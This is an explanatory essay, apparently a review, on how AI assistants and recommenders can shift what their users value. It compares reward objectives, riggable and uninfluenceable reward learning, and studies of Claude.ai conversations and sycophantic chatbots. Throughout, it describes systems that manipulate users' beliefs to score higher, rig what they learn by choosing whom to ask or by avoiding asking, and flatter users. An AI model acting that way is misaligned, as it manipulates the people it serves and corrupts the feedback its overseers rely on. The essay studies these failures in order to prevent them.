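Final reward scores the whole sequence by the values the person ends up with. The rationale is that people judge better in hindsight, but it gives the worst result for Bob. Showing him the theories three times scores 300, because influenced Bob later approves even of the first showing, while doing nothing scores 30. The best policy under final reward is therefore the self-ratifying recommendation, which changes Bob into someone who approves of it. Converting him scores higher than doing nothing even with a horizon of one step, by 100 to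 10, whereas under real-time reward it needed three.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can be unsafe even if the system learns the user's values early, which might have been enough in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

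Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep pushing, because that is what the ambitious Derek wanted. The poet he becomes scores his life at −10 per step for as long as the pushing continues. The policy also moves him away from the values it was supposed to serve, although initial reward didn't reward the system for changing them. Ignoring a person's later values therefore doesn't stop a system from changing what that person values, since getting what someone wants now may require them to become a person who no longer wants it.

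Real-time reward does better here, because it includes the poet's misery, so the assistant leaves Derek alone. Final reward produces an odder policy, in which the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then stops. He reverts to his old ambition in time for the final assessment, and then approves of all the years of poetry he hated.

### Looking further ahead, or less far

A developer might hope to prevent unwanted influence by changing the system's planning horizon. A system trained to look only one step ahead cannot learn a plan that takes ten steps. Influence may also fail to increase total reward over a short horizon, as in Bob's case, where conversion under real-time reward yields no net gain within two steps.

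Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind, no chance events and a change that the system can't undo. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without the change, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough. This holds however strongly the person originally objected, because the objection lowers the total score by a fixed amount, while the gain repeats at every step.

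Short horizons have the opposite weakness, because they leave out delayed losses. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so it is the best choice only for a system that doesn't look far enough ahead to account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system with a longer horizon might also learn to addict its users.

Lengthening the horizon can make influence the better option and then make it the worse one again. In one constructed case, influence scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while every step without influence scores 1. The total with influence is −20 over two steps, 10 over six and 15 over sixteen, compared with 2, 6 and 16 without it. Influence scores higher only at horizons from six to fifteen steps, so a developer who tested the system at five steps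 and at sixteen would not see that it can be the better option.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. Suppose it picks one video at a time, choosing whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction depends on everything that follows the choice, so the system is less short-sighted than it seems. If the developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will approach the policy a long-term planner would choose.

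### The eight objectives

Besides the three objectives above, Carroll and colleagues consider five others.

| Objective | Whose values count | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | She is the one living through that step | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change is acceptable if it secures her approval |
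| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If later values don't count, there seems no reason to change them | It locks in her first values and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step under the no-action baseline | It leaves room for her to develop | It gives no credit for improving on the baseline, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
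| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but only policies that leave her development as it would have been are allowed | It rules out influence altogether | It may leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no regard for later ones | A system that ignores the future can't plan to shape it | It allows clickbait, keeps an influenced Bob influenced, and makes the system less capable |
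| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct, such as those sought by extrapolated volition | If some values are right, the system should use them | Someone has to choose them, and serving them may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the system could produce | No self is worse off than if the system had done nothing | It often permits only inaction |

Natural-shifts reward is the most direct answer to lock-in. Suppose Bob starts out influenced. Without the system, he would return to his original state of mind after one step, so influenced Bob scores the first step and original Bob scores the rest. Over three steps, the best policy is to show him the conspiracy theories once and then stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, so he isn't locked in. But this result depends on how Bob would have changed without the system. If he would have stayed a conspiracy theorist,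 influenced Bob would score every step and the system would keep showing him the theories.

Derek's case shows another limit. If the assistant left him alone, he would remain an ambitious man who doesn't write, so it scores every step by his ambition and still pushes him into poetry.

### Requiring every self to agree

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. It starts from a property called unambiguous desirability, the UD in its name. A policy π has this property if every self the system could produce scores it at least as high as inaction:

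EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total utility, judged by the values of θ, and π_noop is the policy that always does nothing. The developer picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

This rule allows good influence and prevents bad influence. Tutors and therapists are meant to help people change, and a blanket ban on influence would stop them. Unlike Pettigrew's average, the rule compares only scores that the same self gives, so it doesn't require putting two selves' scores on a common scale.

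Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, is the example that shows the rule at its best. An assistant could convince Taylor to do either. The self who becomes a cook will prefer cooking and the self who becomes a teacher will prefer teaching, so the case is ambiguous. But the present Taylor and both future selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The rule doesn't specify which, so an assistant whose developer had a deal with a cookery school could steer Taylor towards cooking and still comply.

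In most of the paper's examples, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, original Bob gives doing nothing a total of 30. If the system shows him the theories even once, the highest total he can give is 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so every policy except inaction fails by his values. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −300 and would welcome almost anything else, but he can't block it, because the rule only compares other policies with inaction. The rule ensures that no self is worse off than under inaction, but inaction can still leave a self very badly off.

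The choice of baseline can therefore decide the outcome, with the rule protecting whatever would happen if the assistant said nothing. If the teacher would otherwise stay at the school, the assistant is not allowed to talk her into the job, since her present self prefers staying by 6 to 5. If she had already accepted the offer and would otherwise go, it is not allowed to talk her out of going, because the consultant she could become would prefer the new job by 9 to 2.

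More capable systems would face more vetoes, because the rule counts every self that some policy could produce, even a policy no developer would use. If an assistant became persuasive enough to turn Bob into someone who hated all advice, that possible Bob could veto good advice to the actual Bob. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no policy passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is sensible for a conspiracy feed, but the rule could just as easily block a tutor because a pupil might have become someone who despised learning.

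### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same mathematics to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired and won't want one.

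These numbers are the same as Bob's. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must give the same verdict in both cases. Over three steps, real-time reward favours influencing both people, and ParetoUD forbids influencing either. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, every such formula is wrong about at least one of them.

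The intuition about Diana can be disputed, since she may have good reason to want to rest. But the argument requires only one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers, and it would be surprising if there were none.

A critic could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant and express it as scores. The objection still has some merit, because Bob's conversion works by giving him false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not deceive anyone. Diana may also have installed the trainer because she wanted to become more active. The model has no direct way to record either fact. It treats beliefs and values as a single state of mind, and it lets people score what the system does but not the change from one state of mind to another.

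### Updating quickly to present values

Some researchers have responded to lock-in by having assistants keep up with their users. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, the assistant has a learned picture M of those values, and E stands for the values that best suit current social conditions. At every step:

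- the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards E, as she learns from experience;
- they also move a fraction α towards M, because the assistant reflects her earlier values back at her;
- the assistant's picture moves a fraction λ towards her actual values.

If conditions change at a steady pace, the user ends up behind them by

(1 + α/λ) / w steps

With the default settings in the paper's simulations (w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the delay is 40 steps, twice the 20 steps it would be without an assistant. If the assistant adopted the user's latest values at every step (λ = 1), the delay would be only 22 steps. Tomašev and colleagues also find that recovery from sudden shocks takes much longer if the assistant has a strong pull and updates slowly. They therefore favour rapid updating, along with a weaker pull while the user is adjusting.

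Rapid updating would help Bob if he were a conspiracy theorist and a friend talked him out of it. The assistant would update to his new values and stop showing him the theories, whereas under initial reward it would convert him again. Rapid updating helps less if nobody intervenes. Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar proposal, in which the system makes a new plan at every step using the person's current values. This system leaves original Bob alone but keeps showing the theories to influenced Bob, who would recover if it stopped. However quickly it updates, he still wants the theories because it is still showing them to him.

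The same system would treat Derek even more strangely, pushing him into poetry while he was ambitious, stopping once he hated it, and starting again when his ambition returned. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could cause similar swings. In Derek's case, they could occur even if the system read his values perfectly.

Their results also depend on treating E as the right direction for people to change. If most of Bob's neighbours took up conspiracy theories, and believing them made it easier to get along, the model would count his conversion as successful adaptation. An assistant that held him to his old values would lower his score. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish adaptive changes from harmful ones, and that holding on to older values might protect people if, for example, society turned against human rights. The proposal is a good way to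 correct an assistant's outdated picture of its user, but it cannot show whether the user's new values deserve to be followed.

### Adding constraints to endorsement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect AI systems to influence what people want no matter what developers do, and propose limits on that influence. A system should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only through policies that satisfy five conditions, which they call meta-preferences. They present these conditions as a sketch, with many details still open.

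One condition, reflective endorsement, requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, stay below a set limit. This resembles final reward, except that it is a minimum requirement rather than something to maximise.

Requiring endorsement only from the final state is a weak condition, because it permits a system to convert Bob permanently, even though it forbids converting him and letting him recover. If the system does nothing for three steps, original Bob is content at the end and the policy passes. If it shows him the theories three times, influenced Bob is delighted and that policy passes too. But if it shows them twice and then stops, Bob recovers, looks back and objects, so that policy fails.

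The other four conditions have to make up for this.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. It would count against a feed that someone keeps watching but wishes he could stop watching. It doesn't clearly protect Bob, because he may have less inner conflict as a wholehearted conspiracy theorist than he did before.

**Bounded influence** limits how far the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If original Bob is 0 and influenced Bob is 1, converting him moves him 1 away from the no-action baseline, so any limit below 1 forbids it. The condition also prevents lock-in. If Bob starts out influenced, he would return to 0 under the baseline, so keeping him at 1 counts as influence.

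Unlike endorsement, this condition protects Bob regardless of what he says afterwards. But it would also forbid nudging Diana, because her numbers are the same as his. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction, since a system that helped the person off that path would use up its allowance.

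The formula can also miss influence because it compares average preferences. Suppose a user is at 0, undecided between political camps at −1 and 1, and the system tosses a coin to decide which camp to push her into. Her expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero, even though the system is certain to make her a partisan. A developer could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence.

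**Epistemic integrity** requires that the system not be expected to increase factual error in any belief that shapes the person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran can state this condition because their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences. It forbids converting Bob if the theories are false, and allows nudging Diana if the trainer tells her nothing untrue. It therefore distinguishes two cases that any formula based only on their scores would treat the same. The developer has to know which claims are false, which will sometimes be hard, but doesn't have to decide whose values are better.

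**Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This could support a trial year at the consulting firm over a resignation. The definition is hard to test on Bob's example because the system makes every move and the numbers don't show whether he could turn it off.

The added conditions provide much of the protection that endorsement cannot. Bounded influence and epistemic integrity each protect Bob without depending on his later approval, so they would protect him just as well if developers dropped the endorsement condition. The endorsement condition is more useful against a different failure, in which a system obeys someone's first wishes and leaves that person miserable. It would stop an assistant from making Derek a poet and keeping him one, because as a poet, he would object.

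The conditions offer less protection when a change involves no false beliefs. If the assistant picked an accurate memoir to make the teacher want the consulting job, that would satisfy epistemic integrity. It would also satisfy reflective endorsement, since she would later be glad she had read the memoir. Bounded influence could rule it out, but only if the developers had estimated what she would have come to want without the assistant and decided how far the assistant could move her from that.

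## Learning what people want without gaining from changing it

Limits on influence restrain an assistant but leave it with something to gain from changing its user. Developers could instead try to remove that gain. If making the teacher love competition could not raise the assistant's score, training would not reward the assistant for finding the memoir most likely to do so.

### Choosing which parent to ask

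A system that learns its goal while acting can affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so he will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If he knows that his mother will say banker and his father will say doctor, he scores highest by asking his mother. He determines the answer by choosing whom to ask, even though he seems to be learning what he should do.

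An assistant that learns the teacher's values from her approval a year later can do the same. It will learn that she values consulting if it recommends the job, and teaching if it recommends staying.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. Let h be a complete record of what the system did and observed, R a candidate reward function, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process gives to R after h. The average of the candidates, weighted by probability, is

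e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R

A learning process is unriggable if the sum

Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far (hₘ). In other words, nothing the system does can change what it should expect to learn.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts outside the system's control. Let μ stand for one way the world might be. The condition is that, for some fixed set of probabilities P(R | μ),

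P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The system's observations help it work out which world it is in, but its actions don't change which goal is right in that world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable, as the child's case shows:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if he asks his mother | Chance of "banker" if he asks his father | Type of learning |
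|---|---|---|---|
| His parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother will say banker and his father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child cannot improve his odds by choosing which parent to ask, but no fact determines which career is right for him. If his mother would say banker and his father would say doctor, the answer still depends on whom he asks.

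A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse by every goal it could end up with. Suppose that asking his mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career he pursues. As a banker, he would score 9 after asking her and 10 after asking his father. As a doctor, he would score 0 and 1. Asking his father is better for either career. But if the child knows that his mother will say banker and his father will say doctor, he still asks his mother, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Similarly, an assistant that learned from later approval might send the teacher on a course that she would consider a waste of time both as a teacher and as a consultant, because it made her easier to please. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable learner never involves a certain loss of this kind.

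Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program's goal is to win for that side. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal, so that it will play one side but aim for the other to win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by reversing the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. It could not do this if the coin alone determined the goal.

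### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells a system to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write the goal itself. If the designer instead tells it to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the system never been switched on, the system gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes is not evidence of what the person would have written.

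The researchers tested this on a small grid, where a robot could collect money (the banker's goal, worth 10) or a stethoscope (the doctor's, worth 1), and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The father stood closer to the robot than the mother. An ordinary learner adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual learner used the answer the mother would give under a fixed default plan, which the researchers treated as correct.

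- When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the ordinary learner walked over to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. The counterfactual learner went straight to the money and scored 9.9.
- When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner avoided asking. It remained officially undecided, took the money and expected 4.9, but scored −0.1 by the correct goal. The counterfactual learner scored 0.9.
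- When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's answers, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual learner.

The second result is the most worrying for assistants, because an assistant might avoid asking a user what she wants if her answer would make its task harder.

A process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad, as it would be if a robot learned what the mother wanted and did the opposite. Uninfluenceable processes are also hard to design. Armstrong and colleagues expect any process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to specify a great deal in advance.

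### Estimating the values a person would have had

For the teacher, the envelope would contain the values she would have developed without ever consulting the assistant. Nobody can observe these values, so a developer has to estimate them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with simulated users, whose real preferences they could check. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders, then used it to predict how a new one would change their preferences. They compared the predicted changes with two "safe" alternatives. In one, users kept their initial preferences. In the other, preferences developed as they would if items were recommended at random, a stand-in for having no recommender.

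The simulation was designed to make users with certain preferences more predictable, which created an incentive for a long-term recommender to push users towards those preferences. Another long-term recommender was then trained to choose content that also scored well by both sets of safe preferences. The table gives the average results when training and scoring used the simulated users' real preferences.

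| Preferences used to score the content | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender was the most engaging, but users would have disliked its choices if it had not changed what they wanted. Training on all three scores largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

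A real developer would have to rely on the predictive model, which ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the total for the manipulative one. When the researchers also trained the recommenders on the model, it estimated 7.17 for the ordinary long-term recommender, whose real total was 3.36. Its estimate for the recommender trained on all three scores was much closer, at 15.15 against a real total of 15.52. A developer who approved any system above a fixed threshold could therefore approve a manipulative one by mistake.

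The random baseline is also debatable. When the simulated users were shown random content, their preferences still drifted, in the opposite direction to the drift caused by the other recommenders. A random feed is also an influence, and few people would choose what they read at random.

### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the system affect people's preferences but stop it from gaining by doing so. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it.

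Their illustration is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the man's position as delicate and change how the robot scores its actions. If a is an action, ā a default action such as doing nothing, and Z the delicate part of the world, then

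- the ordinary score is U(a, Z_a), where Z is as the action would leave it;
- the path-specific score is U(a, Z_ā), where Z is as the default would leave it.

Under the second score, the robot has to plan as if the man will still be on the path even if it pushes him. Pushing him gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. But if he falls in by accident, the robot can take the short one. It adapts to changes in the delicate part of the world without being rewarded for causing them.

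An assistant built this way would score the consulting job by the values the teacher would have had without its advice. If she would otherwise have stayed at the school, the job scores 3 in the three-self table instead of 9, so the 9 is no longer a reason to recommend it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific scoring on simulated readers who grew more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. The readers' preferences changed more slowly than before, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change preferences is therefore enough only if accidental influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many sides. But the content that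 most interests a person might also radicalise her, and a system that only tried to interest her would then do harm without gaining from the change.

Path-specific scores are also hard to measure. The developer needs to know what would happen if the assistant acted but the user's values developed as though it hadn't. That combination never occurs, so experiments alone can't reveal it over more than one step. The developer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

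Later work has examined both the incentive and the baseline. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes having an incentive to control something from intending to affect it. The incentive depends on whether the best policies would benefit from control, while the intention depends on why the system chose its policy. In the 2024 comparison by Carroll and colleagues, natural-shifts reward, which uses a similar baseline, still led the system to push Derek into poetry and did not count any improvement on the baseline.

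### Change that a person would welcome

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat a person's values as fixed or as drifting on their own, so they give a system no credit for change that the person would welcome. Suppose a child gives a value of 2 to an afternoon of piano practice and 6 to an afternoon of play, and would keep those values without lessons. After years of lessons, she would give playing music a value of 9. A tutor scored by the values she would have had without lessons gets only a 2 for each afternoon of practice, so it would score higher by letting her play. A therapist scored the same way would have the same problem with a client who avoids company.

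Tomašev and colleagues warn that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Some tests of today's assistants lean towards such anchoring. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, deducts points for subtly steering a user away from a value she has stated, including by offering counterarguments she didn't ask for. This would discourage the memoir trick, but also discourage an assistant from mentioning an objection that the user would have been glad to hear.

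It is also unclear whether an uninfluenceable system would have anything to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an early online post about the idea, one reader argues that many of a person's everyday wishes probably exist before the system starts, but her preferences about long-term outcomes may not exist in enough detail to act on. Another replies that those preferences are already implicit in how her brain works. If the first reader is right, an assistant can't discover which career the teacher will value in twenty years, because there is no fact about it yet.

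Defenders have two replies. Carroll and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that their list of safe changes is deliberately incomplete. They treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate a recommender, and they explicitly don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. A developer could add the effects of good teaching to the list. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people from trying to keep them the same, so their method doesn't penalise a tutor if the child comes to love music.

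These replies work well for a news feed, where nobody asked for a change of values. They are less convincing for a tutor or therapist, because a system that gains nothing from a change has no reason to try to produce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a model in which a person has settled desires and only gradually learns what they are, and this would help in some cases. If the child had a taste for music all along, the tutor could count her later judgement as evidence of it. But the model doesn't apply if the lessons created the taste. The tutor then needs some other permission to change her, most obviously from the child or her parents, before the lessons begin.

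### Consent to the process

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that such permission could draw on. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes he were free of a racist instinct. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. Someone might be happy to become more patient through practice but object to doing so through subliminal messages.

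Asking the present self about the process adds an entry to her row of the three-self table. The teacher prefers staying by 6 to 5, but she might accept a year at the firm as a fair way to find out whether she could love the work. She might also refuse a year of messages designed to make her love it, even if both would produce the same 9. Her consent can't be a product of the change, because she gives it before the change begins.

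Developers can't assume that people consent to AI influencing them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. That doesn't mean the other 82% agreed to be influenced.

An assistant could manipulate consent by choosing how to ask for it. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. The assistant could also soften the teacher's views on influence before asking, or get her agreement to one small step at a time. Having her complete a neutral form that describes the whole process, before she receives any advice, would make these tactics harder.

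Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always follows the later request, her first instruction gives her no protection, and if it never does, she can't reverse that instruction. Alice could specify at the start how to cancel the instruction, for example by repeating the later request after waiting a day.

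### Independent judges and witnesses

Someone the choice won't change could judge the advice instead. This adds a fourth row to the table, with values that stay the same whichever option the teacher takes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related technique called decoupled approval, which trains a system on feedback about a different action from the one it took. If the system flatters a rater, her next rating is for a different action, so training shouldn't tend to reinforce the flattery.

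The assistant could still choose the judge, just as the child chose which parent to ask. If one of the teacher's friends admires ambition and another distrusts it, the assistant can get either verdict by choosing which friend to consult. The developer could prevent this by drawing the judge at random from a panel that the assistant can't contact. The verdict would then depend on facts outside the assistant's control, as Armstrong and colleagues require. But the judge would still apply her own values to someone else's life, and if she has lived neither of the possible lives, she may understand both poorly.

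People who have taken each option know more about it. Their testimony helps fill in the two lower rows of the table and shows the teacher that people who stayed are satisfied too. Similarly, someone deciding whether to become a vampire would find her vampire friends less persuasive if she also met people who had refused and were glad of it.

However, choosing a life may itself inflate witnesses' reported preference for it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Suppose this effect adds 2 points to the chosen life and takes 2 from the other. Without it, the consultant's 9 and 2 would be 7 and 4, and the settled teacher's 3 and 8 would be 5 and 6. The teacher's current ratings are also 5 and 6, so staying would have changed her values only through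 the effect of having chosen.

The easiest way to bias testimony is to choose who gives it. A firm can introduce the teacher to its happiest consultants, and even an honest survey of current staff leaves out everyone who quit. She would learn more from a random sample of teachers who received similar offers, including those who accepted and later went back to teaching.

### Trials and delays

A reversible trial lets the teacher test the middle row herself. Ideally, it lasts long enough for her to learn what the work is like but ends before it changes what she wants. The work may start to change what she wants before she has learned what it is like, so a term back at the school should follow.

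The firm could manipulate a trial by giving her its most exciting projects first, or by making it hard to leave. Kanwal and Tran note that people tend to persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it, even when stopping would be better. If she has sold her house, going back will be hard even if the terms of the trial allow it. She should therefore agree on a return date in advance and make returning the default, so that staying at the firm requires a new decision.

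The easiest safeguard is for the developer to wait before counting her approval. This works well against enthusiasm that fades. If a persuasive conversation raises her score for the job from 5 to 9 and the effect wears off within a month, a rating after two months will be more reliable than one on the day. But if the advice changes her gradually, the longer the developer waits, the more strongly she will approve of advice she would have rejected at the start. For example, if each year at the firm moved her values half the remaining distance towards a consultant's, she would rate the two lives 7 and 4 after one year, 8 and 3 after two, and 8.5 and 2.5 after three.

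Several ratings would show which way her opinion was moving, but not why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change in someone's moral preferences before deciding whether an AI system should follow it, because a later answer may reflect a better-formed view or only inconsistency. An assistant that stayed in touch with the teacher could also keep her enthusiasm high until the survey, and a developer could pick whichever survey date gave the best results. Fixing the date in advance and cutting off contact would prevent both. But her answer would still depend on which life the assistant had recommended, so a system that learned from it would still be riggable.

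## Chatbots and the people who rate them: approval before and after

Developers rarely wait as long as a year to ask whether users approve of a chatbot's responses. On Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot, users can press thumbs up or thumbs down during the conversation. Such a rating reflects the user's judgment before she changes, or after the conversation has already changed her. A few users return to the same conversation after acting on the advice and say how it went, which gives researchers some evidence of their later judgment.

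### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm to a user's judgement: false beliefs, value judgements that are not really her own, and actions that go against her values. Because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly measured features of a conversation that make these harms more likely.

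One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On values, for example, a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion counts as mild, and one who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of those that people gave. The table uses rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

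| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it might severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

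Users asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and it told them. It usually did not pressure them. Some asked it to write messages to a partner and apparently sent those messages word for word.

The definition of a distorted value judgement favours the earlier self. In Anthropic's example, someone thinking of leaving a job begins to give titles or pay more weight than values she actually holds, such as creative fulfilment. Similarly, if a conversation made the teacher want to win, it would count as having distorted her judgement, even if she later decided that she had been timid. Sharma and colleagues believe that people have to discover their values for themselves. But a grader who sees one transcript can hardly tell whether a user has discovered a value or lost one, so in practice the method protects the values the user arrived with.

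### Thumbs up, then regret

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

They also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) contained signs that a user had acted against her own values. They found no signs of distorted value judgements in the main sample, but they found some in the rated sample.

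Users who had acted against their values gave these conversations fewer thumbs up than average. Many had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average. Like Bob, the conspiracy theorist in the formal models, they approved of what had changed them. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of a conspiracy theory, and most still believed it.

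The data can't establish that people approve of bad advice until they act on it, because the grader identified actions against a user's values partly by the user's expressions of regret. Low ratings in that group are therefore close to guaranteed, and someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with it would probably not be in the group. High ratings were more likely in the group with false beliefs, because the grader identified new beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

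The study also compares different people, not the same people at two times. A user who regretted a message a month later would be counted only if she went back to the conversation to say so. So we know that some people regret following advice they asked for and accepted, but not how common this is.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and unacceptable, according to their 2025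 preprint.

After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

Another 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

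These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the critical version may have produced part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Their measures differed somewhat from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that flattery alone may affect people's view of a conflict less than the first experiments imply.

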